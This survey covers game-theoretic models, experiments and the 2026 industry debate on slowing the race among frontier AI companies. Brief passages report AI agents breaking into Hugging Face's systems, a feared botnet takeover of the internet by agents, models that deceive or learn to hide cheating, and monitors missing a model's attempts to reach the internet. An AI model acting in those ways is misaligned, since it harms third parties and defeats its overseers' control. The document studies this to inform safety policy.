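With these numbers, the companies' self-interest gives everyone else little protection. At a hazard of 5% a year, the companies race even though the chance of disaster over five years is 22%, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would pace more readily if they also considered the harm to society.

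Pacing also becomes harder if the companies start too late. Suppose they are level but already above the threshold, with a hazard of 15%. They would have to pause until safety caught up, and their existing models would remain dangerous in the meantime. With the numbers used here, pausing is better for both companies than racing on only if safety can catch up within about a year.

Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive. If the threshold moved at 80% of full speed, the cutoffs would fall from 10% and 20% to 4% and 8%. But if the hazard rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can still exist even with very fast safety research, because the racers would spend a long time only slightly above the threshold, where the danger is small.

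### Hidden progress and decisions to stop for good

Companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay before a new model becomes visible to rivals, earns money or creates danger. A company that has promised to pace can secretly race during the delay. If the delay is two years and the threshold moves at half speed, the company that cheats is a year's work ahead by the time its rival finds out.

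Pacing then lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the same numbers, the delay can be at most about six months at a hazard of 11% a year and about three years at 15%. Above 20%, pacing lasts however long the delay is, because racing is too dangerous even for a company with a secret lead. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators such as METR.

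This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information can make a race more dangerous. In their model the teams choose only once, so teams that learn the race is close just take more risks. When companies can respond to each other, information also lets each one respond to a rival's sprint, which makes sprinting less rewarding. Real companies can do this, so regular inspections should help them keep an agreement to slow down. Without an agreement, publishing a close ranking could still do harm.

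The weakest part of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is the safety threshold. In the model, both companies know exactly where the threshold is and how fast it moves, while real researchers disagree about whether current AI models are already too dangerous. The companies also can't raise the threshold by spending more on safety, although real AI companies do much of the safety research themselves. The model has only two companies, while at least three were close to the front of the race in late 2026.

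An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models companies that can stop but never restart. The danger comes from developing new technology, not from using existing technology, so it ends when both companies stop. This assumption fits the fear that some future AI model will cross an unknown threshold.

If each company immediately sees when the other stops, competition can do only limited damage. Neither company goes beyond the point where the danger of advancing outweighs the extra profit it would make if its rival stood still, because a company that stops there knows its rival will stop too. In some cases both stop exactly where a monopolist would, because a rival's progress does not change the percentage by which a company's own progress raises its profit.

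This limit can disappear if a company takes long enough to find out that its rival has stopped. Both may then race forever, which makes a disaster certain. Distrust has a similar effect. If each company thinks it fairly likely that the other would not stop under any circumstances, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, faster monitoring can even backfire, since each company may prefer to wait until it sees the other stop first.

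### How much the contest adds

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate two reasons why companies go too fast. They compete for a commercial prize, and they ignore the danger their speed creates for others (the hazard externality) because they don't bear it themselves.

Gan's model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies decides what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable, spends 5% on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Each company's compute doubles every six months. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes all later models less dangerous, so a slower company has more of this knowledge when it reaches each level of capability. But it also spends more months at each level, which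 adds some danger.

Gan calls the benefit of going slower the value of a month. It is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of H means a chance of disaster of 1 − e^(−H). Companies go faster until the value of a month rises to a minimum they require, which Gan calls the hurdle. If one rule sets the same research share for everyone to maximise the companies' joint payoff, the hurdle is only the monthly discount rate, r. For racing companies it is:

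N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, κ measures how strongly arriving early improves a company's chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary impatience, which the common rule also includes. The hazard externality adds 0.5 points, because each company's speed endangers all three but each counts only its own loss. The contest adds the other 7.5 points, because a company that speeds up takes some of its rivals' chance of winning without making the prize any bigger.

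| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

In Gan's model, a common rule would lower the chance of disaster by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone would lower it by 63 points, or about 91% of that reduction, but the contest's share depends on which cause is removed first. If Gan first makes each company count all the danger that its own research adds, the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 33% with the contest still in place, and the contest explains only the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The two causes reinforce each other, and averaging the two calculations attributes 65%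 of the reduction to the contest.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, rather than estimating the racing speed and the danger from data. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and chose κ to produce that share. The model shows that if companies do race this fast in such danger, impatience and the hazard externality are too weak to explain it by themselves. Because Gan assumed these inputs, the model can't show that the contest makes real companies race this fast.

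If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed speed, because the other two forces alone push companies beyond it. Gan reports median estimates of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers, but these are not conditional on a full-speed race, which should be more dangerous than the average future.

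The 69-month figure also depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Companies that spend only 0.06% of their compute on capability research can finish in that time because their total compute grows almost 3,000-fold. Investors might not pay for so many chips if a rule barred companies from using nearly all of them to build better models. The companies in Gan's model also ignore income from customers during the period, although OpenAI and Anthropic need that income to keep going.

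### More rivals, open publication and one company's restraint

Adding companies usually makes a race more dangerous. In Gan's model, two companies spend 11% of their compute on capability research and have a 53% chance of causing a disaster. Four or five companies spend 95%, the maximum the model allows, and the chance of disaster is 81%. The risk rises because each company has more rivals to take the prize from.

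Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of companies, all of them race even though each expects to lose on average from achieving AGI. In some of these cases, mergers or a cautious public developer can help.

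In some cases, adding teams reduces the risk. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when teams know only their own capabilities, enmity is 0.5 and µ is 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Gan's model also treats all companies as identical, so a newcomer can't be more careful than the others or persuade them to copy its methods. In this model, the founding of Anthropic would have increased the danger. It could instead have reduced the danger overall if Anthropic's example made other companies more careful, as Dario Amodei's idea of a race to the top would suggest.

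Gan found that open publication is a surprising remedy for racing. If every company immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable, none can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each company's research also speeds up everyone's progress and adds to everyone's danger in the same proportion. A company weighing more research therefore faces the same trade-off as the whole industry, and all companies slow down to the pace of the common rule.

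This works only if publication is complete and immediate. A company that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again. Publication would also help foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out. Gan models only the danger that AI systems escape their developers' control, so the result doesn't account for criminals who might misuse the published research. Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in 2025, when it began to delay papers that might help its competitors.

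A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. In Gan's model of three companies, if one cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement under a common rule. If one company makes a smaller cut, to 10%, the chance of disaster falls to 68%, about 30% of the improvement if all three did the same, which would lower it to 52%.

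In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share for the whole period, which may make restraint look less effective than it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, a leader that slows down can start lasting restraint on both sides if its rival intended to pace once it caught up. Much also depends on what a company that is behind would do with a lead it has not earned through caution. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states deciding whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. A state that is behind waits until it has caught up if the rivalry is only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable, but it may not wait if the hostility is strong.

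Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model each company still gains as much from going faster, and the race does not slow down.

The audits could still make companies spend more on safety. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the companies didn't respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would be about 4%. Gan found that companies also raced faster when safety research became more productive, which cancelled 26% to 34% of the benefit.

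The calculation doesn't cover everything an audit might do. For example, an auditor could reduce the danger directly by finding a dangerous flaw and persuading a company to delay a release. Gan acknowledges that the model can't assess how well the monitoring works.

### Whether a worse disaster would stop the race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, the finance researcher Tan (2026) argues that companies might not hold back from releasing AGI, however bad the possible disaster. Tan compares a player that releases AGI first with one that comes second. Both suffer if the AI goes wrong, so the loss from a disaster is the same for either player and cancels out of the comparison.

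Suppose that AGI costs 10 to release and has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it is worth 100 to the player who releases it first and nothing to the other. If it causes a disaster, each player loses 1,000. Releasing first is then worth 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 on average, and letting the rival release it is worth −200, so each player would rather go first even at an expected loss. If the disaster costs each player 2,000 instead, the results are −330 and −400, and going first is still better by 70. Tan calls the range of values in which players release AGI at an expected loss the "suicide region", which grows as the disaster gets worse.

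A player that trusts itself more than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it thinks the rival's AI has only a 75% chance of being safe, coming second is worth −250 when the payoff from a disaster is −1,000, and −500 when it is −2,000. The advantage of going first rises from 120 to 170, so a worse disaster makes this player more eager to win. Sam Altman's 2015 argument that someone other than Google should build AI first had much the same form.

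Tan proposes narrowing the gap between winning and losing. In the example with equal safety, there would be no reason to race if the loser received at least 44% of the value of a safe AGI. A penalty paid only by the player responsible for a disaster would not cancel out either. According to Tan, removing the suicide region would require a penalty of twice each player's loss from a disaster. No company could pay that much after a global catastrophe, and there might be no court left to demand it, so the threat would have to deter companies beforehand.

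The argument depends on the rival releasing its AGI if the first player waits. If both could wait, each would get 0 in the example, which is better than −130. Tan excludes this possibility because the race is already under way.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. If the harm from losing control is large enough compared with the benefit of winning, pausing is the best choice for each state. If the harm is smaller, both may prefer a joint pause but race because neither trusts the other, or the leader may pause while the weaker state tries to overtake it. If the two states are almost level and worry little about losing control, both race.

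Roussel and colleagues think there is currently limited room for a joint pause, but that it is growing as more people take the danger seriously. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. Their affiliation doesn't invalidate their algebra, but nobody knows how bad governments would consider losing control to be.

The earlier example of the two developers shows how both arguments can be right. The prize is still 100 and an untested system still has a 10% chance of causing an accident. The only change is that each developer now loses 1,000 in an accident instead of 60.

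| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 50, 50 | −100, 0 |
| **A skips** | 0, −100 | −50, −50 |

If A expects B to test, the worse accident leads A to test too, since testing is worth 50 and skipping is worth 0. With the smaller loss, A would have skipped. If A expects B to skip, A does better by skipping too, at −50 instead of −100, however bad the accident is. Convincing companies that AI is more dangerous can therefore support an agreement to slow down, but if they are sure their rivals will carry on, it may have no effect or even speed them up.

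### When competition makes products safer

Nearly all these models leave out customers who might avoid a dangerous product. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, for instance, a company's profit depends on how capable its AI models are, not on how safe buyers think they are.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews economic research on accidents and finds that competition's effect on safety depends on who gets hurt. If the victims are customers who can judge how safe a product is, companies can win business by making it safer. When products are close substitutes, companies may even spend more on safety than society would want, to win each other's customers. AI models are fairly close substitutes for many tasks, and a coding assistant that deleted its users' files would soon lose those users to a rival.

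Competition does less for safety if customers can't tell which products are safer. It can also reduce the return on safety research, because each company pays the full cost of a new method up front but sells less when it has more competitors. Rivals may then copy the method without paying for it. A good reputation can make up for customers' lack of information, but Trout reports that this works less well as the number of competitors grows.

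Market pressure for safety is weakest when the victims have never bought anything from the company. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face was not harmed as a customer. Lawsuits can make companies pay for such harm, but only up to what they own. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more from an accident that causes $50 trillion in damage than from one that causes $1 trillion.

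Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, thinks compulsory insurance could help with such very large accidents. An insurer that charged careless developers more would make them pay each year for some of the risk they create, before any accident happened. But the insurer would have to identify the careless developers, which is difficult when no such disaster has ever happened.

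## What experiments with people show about behaviour in a race

Mathematical models of a race assume that each company works out and makes its best choice. Researchers can check whether people behave that way by paying them to take part in a simulated race with fixed rules. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online between June 2024 and July 2025, of whom 340 finished. Each player took the part of a company racing against one other company.

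### One race, round by round

In every round, both players choose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns more points. If both players choose Safe, each earns 1 point, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players get 50 each.

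The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who tie face the same risk, but those who lose face none.

Here is an invented game with the maximum set at 60%:

| Round | A | B | Points (A, B) | Total steps (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
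| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6, 2.4 | 1, 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2, 2 | 2.5, 3 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 4, 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 5.5, 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1, 1 | 6.5, 6 |

The race ends after round 5 and A wins by half a step. A has 108.4 points, worth £2.17, but chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds and so has a 36% chance of losing them all, which brings A's average score down to 69 points. B keeps 6.6 points, or 13p. If A had chosen Safe in round 4, the players would have tied and A's average score would have been about 43 points.

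A player's best choice depends on the rival's. With a 60% maximum, two players who always choose Safe average 59 points each, and two who always choose Unsafe average 27. A player who always chooses Safe against a rival who always chooses Unsafe gets about 5. Two players who trust each other do best if both choose Safe, but a player who expects the rival to always choose Unsafe does better by choosing Unsafe too.

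### What the players did

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions. They expected more Safe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip bets, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels, and the researchers detected no link between a player's choice of bet and how often that player chose Unsafe.

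The researchers also built a model in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. At its main setting, the model predicted that 98% of choices would be Unsafe when the maximum risk was 60%, but 2% when it was 90%. The model fitted the real players better when earnings had very little influence on which strategies spread.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after seeing that players had not behaved as the original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in a regression that allowed for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also played at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group.

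After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from round 2 onwards. The clearest was a link between a player's choice and the rival's previous one. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.61). For example, a player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time.

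The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each further step a player was behind was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the calculation. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again were slightly lower for players who were further behind. In a simpler regression that did not separate these situations, players who were behind were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

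Players may also have chosen Unsafe for a reason other than fear. Under the rules, only winners and players who tie can suffer a setback, so someone who expects to lose can collect the higher pay for Unsafe choices at no risk. A real company in last place has no such protection if its AI model causes a disaster.

### Why these patterns need a new experiment

A researcher who searches a dataset for patterns will find some by luck. If a researcher runs ten independent tests for effects that don't exist, at least one will pass the usual 5% significance threshold about 40% of the time. Registering a prediction in advance avoids this problem because the researcher can't choose it after seeing which pattern looks strongest.

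If the rival's last move had no effect, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong about once in 500 tries (p = 0.002). But the size of the estimated effect depends on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance a type of regression that gives each pair of players its own baseline. With that method, the coefficient was 0.28 instead of 0.61 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

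It is also hard to tell who was influencing whom. If person A likes choosing Unsafe and person B copies A, B's Unsafe choices will come just before more Unsafe choices by A, although A would have made them anyway. An experiment could settle this by pairing people with a computer that chose Safe or Unsafe at random.

Every player in the study had a rival and a prize to win, so the experiment can't show how much competition itself raised the number of Unsafe choices.

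### Effort and risk in earlier contests

Economists have run laboratory races for decades, usually measuring how much players spend on research rather than how much risk they take. In most of them, players who fall behind do not try harder. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that players made the most effort when tied, less when leading and least when behind. Aghion (2014) reported two experiments in which stronger competition led rivals who were level to invest more and those who were behind to invest less, especially when time was short.

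Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), in *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races*, also found that rivals invested most when they were close together, and most of their races tended to end with one entrenched leader. However, an earlier experiment by Zizzo (2002), *Racing with uncertainty*, found that leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and that the gap between players mostly did not affect investment in the way theory predicted.

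These results can be consistent with players taking more risks when they are behind. Extra research costs money that a losing player may never get back, whereas a gamble may be the only way to win. For example, a football team that is a goal down in the last minute sends its goalkeeper forward for a corner, leaving its own goal empty. Fernández Domingos and Han cite tournament experiments in which people took more risk when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the prize. Skipping a safety test is more like such a gamble than like spending more on research, so the tournament experiments are the closer comparison for AI safety.

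### Language models as rival companies

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, also had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player version of the race game. They analysed 60 players per model, each paired with another copy of the same model, alongside 340 of the human players.

Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano had similar averages, 56% and 54%, but the rival's last move was the best predictor of people's next choice and the worst of five predictors of GPT-5.4-nano's.

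These figures do not show how the companies would behave. Google's managers might not choose Unsafe when a Gemini model does, and a few words in the prompt can completely change the model's choices. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In the experiments with people, people's measured attitudes to risk had made almost no difference to their choices.

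A language model may also play the game without understanding it. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The larger models may do much better.

The group also ran 180 races among three, four or five copies of the same model, either GPT-5-nano or GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano's share of unsafe choices rose from 16% with three players to 27% with four, then fell to 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano's share stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding players also changed the payoff for each choice, so these races can't isolate the effect of having more competitors.

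None of these games includes a government. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) set up a game in which language models act as regulators, AI developers and users. Researchers can use it to study how developers respond to rules as well as to rivals, though here too the models may not behave like people.

### Role-play exercises

People in a role-play exercise can negotiate, threaten and change their plans, unlike players who can only choose Safe or Unsafe. The best-documented exercise about AI is Intelligence Rising. It typically has four teams, representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A game takes four to five hours.

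In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. They concluded that races were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Teams repeatedly made international agreements, but these were often fragile.

One session in Paris brought together 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes how the American team blocked all chip exports to China within the first hour. The moderator then announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

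The players chose to block the exports, but the moderator decided what happened next. If the people running a game believe that races are dangerous, races in the game will tend to go badly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also had no matching games without a race, so they could not measure how much the race changed players' decisions. The exercises are more useful for finding options that a simple model leaves out, such as export bans, than for estimating how often companies would cut corners.

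Other exercises focus on governments. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, describes one in which participants respond to an AI crisis as advisers to the US government. The exercise lets them rehearse government decisions, but it does not test how developers behave towards each other.

### From players to companies

The players in the Safe and Unsafe game received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more, while executives at Google DeepMind or OpenAI make decisions involving billions of dollars. It isn't obvious how this difference affects behaviour, because larger stakes might make executives more careful or make losing harder to accept.

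An anonymous player also decides alone, within two minutes, and never has to face the rival again. A company has a board that can object, safety staff who can resign or warn the press, and regulators who can investigate. It will deal with the same customers and competitors for years, so a reputation for recklessness could harm it more than losing one race. But a large organisation can divide responsibility among so many people that nobody feels able to stop a launch.

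Players saw exactly what their rival had chosen and how much risk that rival had built up, but AI companies rarely know how much testing a competitor has done. If people respond mainly to a rival's last move, as the exploratory results suggest, companies may respond to rumours about their competitors and wrongly assume that they are cutting corners.

The largest difference between the experiment and a real AI race is that an unlucky winner in the experiment loses only their own earnings, while a serious AI accident could also harm rivals and the public.

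### An experiment with shared risk

Economists already study shared danger with the collective-risk social dilemma, an experimental design in which a group's choices determine whether everyone suffers a loss. *Collective Risk Social Dilemma and Equilibrium Reasoning* (2026), a University of Southampton experiment, uses it to study support for carbon taxes. Pairs of participants consume goods that produce a harmful by-product, which becomes dangerous beyond a tipping point.

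An AI version of the race game could base the risk on both players' choices together. In the invented game, A and B chose Unsafe in 5 of their 10 decisions, so with a maximum risk of 60% there would be a 30% chance that both lost everything. Each Unsafe choice in a five-round race would add 6 percentage points to each player's risk, whereas under the original rules it adds 12 points to the chooser's own risk if that player wins. Selfish players would therefore have less reason to hold back, but players who cared about their rival might hold back as much as before.

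B would have had only 13p to lose, so the researchers should also give each player a starting sum that a disaster would destroy. They could randomly assign pairs to private or shared risk, and have half the pairs in each group compete for the prize while the other half split it equally whatever happened. The first comparison would show whether people take more risks when others bear part of the danger, and the second would show how much competing for the prize adds to their risk-taking. A third person who made no choices but would also lose money in a disaster could stand in for the public.

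## What company leaders, staff, critics and the public say about slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down, and within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had publicly agreed with him. They endorsed pacing, a slowdown that lets safety work keep up, rather than a halt. Some critics think this is far too weak. Others think any slowdown would be a mistake, or that the debate mainly serves the companies taking part in it.

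### The staff letter and Amodei's first essay

Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had raised the subject in July in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) reported on it on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter soon had 1,171 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Amodei. The signatories warned that automated AI research could make systems more capable faster than people learn to understand or control them. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

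The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, which helps explain why senior people at competing companies could sign the same text. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" in which nobody is willing to stop alone. The signatures don't show what share of staff agree, because signing was voluntary.

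Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents with similar motives and greater abilities could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

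1. **Embedded evaluators:** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
2. **Democratic coordination:** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
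3. **Global coordination:** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. That year's models were too weak to deceive people or attack computers in any serious way, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave, so researchers can study how it happens and test remedies. He believes that even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

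This depends on lessons from today's models carrying over to stronger ones. A method that stops a current model from cheating might only train a later one to hide its cheating. More time would help researchers learn this sooner, as Amodei could answer, but it might give them only a warning and not a solution.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes him as writing that the democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. In November he put that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. By his own figures, then, the democracies could not slow down for the year or two he wants unless export controls lengthened the lead or China slowed down too. The third step, which is the hardest, may therefore matter more than the other two.

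### The race to the top

Amodei sees pacing as part of the race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says good safety practices spread between companies mainly through hiring. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect, and rivals can copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

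Amodei admits to a tension in this strategy. Anthropic has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, which is not worthwhile if even the best safety practice is inadequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts staff. Amodei defends the strategy by arguing that many developers can now build powerful AI, so a careful one reduces the overall risk by showing the rest what is possible.

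The spread of embedded evaluators from Anthropic to OpenAI, its closest rival, offers a partial test of his theory. Anthropic promised them on 12 September, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day. About nine weeks later, on 16 November, OpenAI began a pilot with four outside organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

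Altman's pledge to give assessors employee-level access seems to have weakened in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the pilot does not give them that access. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a later, looser agreement with the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge. The pilot may still grow into the full arrangement, but so far the race to the top has produced a real measure that is smaller than the one Altman promised.

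### What Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed

Altman wrote on 12 September: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He has since said that progress will still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases and monitoring have significant costs. According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), he added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements and for international work on when development should slow or stop.

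Musk gave the shortest endorsement, "Dario is right." He has also suggested giving competitors a week or two to examine each new model, because they understand the technology better than officials do and have an incentive to keep one another honest. But they would also have an incentive to exaggerate a rival's faults and study its methods.

Hassabis wrote that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details needed work. Earlier in 2026 he had proposed a standards body to test frontier models, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the American securities industry uses to supervise its own brokers. He thought industry would probably have to fund the body so that it could afford good researchers and enough compute. A body funded by the companies might hesitate to fail their models.

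Hassabis's message did not oblige Google to do anything. He had given up daily control of Google DeepMind five weeks earlier, and at the end of November his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, still aimed to reach AGI first.

Two other executives rejected a coordinated slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that each company already has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models safely, and would face "significant liability" for harm. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most AI developers, said market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws".

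| Leader | Position in September 2026 | Main steps by his company by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slow down, in three steps | White House Accord, embedded evaluators, a delay to its next model |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agrees with pacing | White House Accord, a pilot with four outside assessors |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Agrees with the direction | White House Accord |
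| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | White House Accord |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company should ensure its own safety | White House Accord |

Commercial interests could explain support for a slowdown as easily as opposition to it. A limit on the pace of development across the industry would help the leading companies stay ahead, while a trailing company such as Meta or xAI might welcome the chance to catch up or resent being held back. Meta and xAI rank similarly, yet their executives took opposite sides, so market position alone doesn't predict what an executive will say.

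AI companies have also sought very large sums from investors while voicing concern about safety. In September Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Later that month OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

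### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump had blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six company leaders: Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

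Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
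3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Banks and other large companies use similar layers because people who run a control are poor judges of whether it works. If a monitoring program missed a fifth of a model's attempts to reach the internet, the engineers who built it might not notice. The internal team could find the gap by staging its own attempts, and the auditor could check that those attempts were realistic. If managers then refused to delay a launch, the board committee would hear about it from someone who did not report to those managers.

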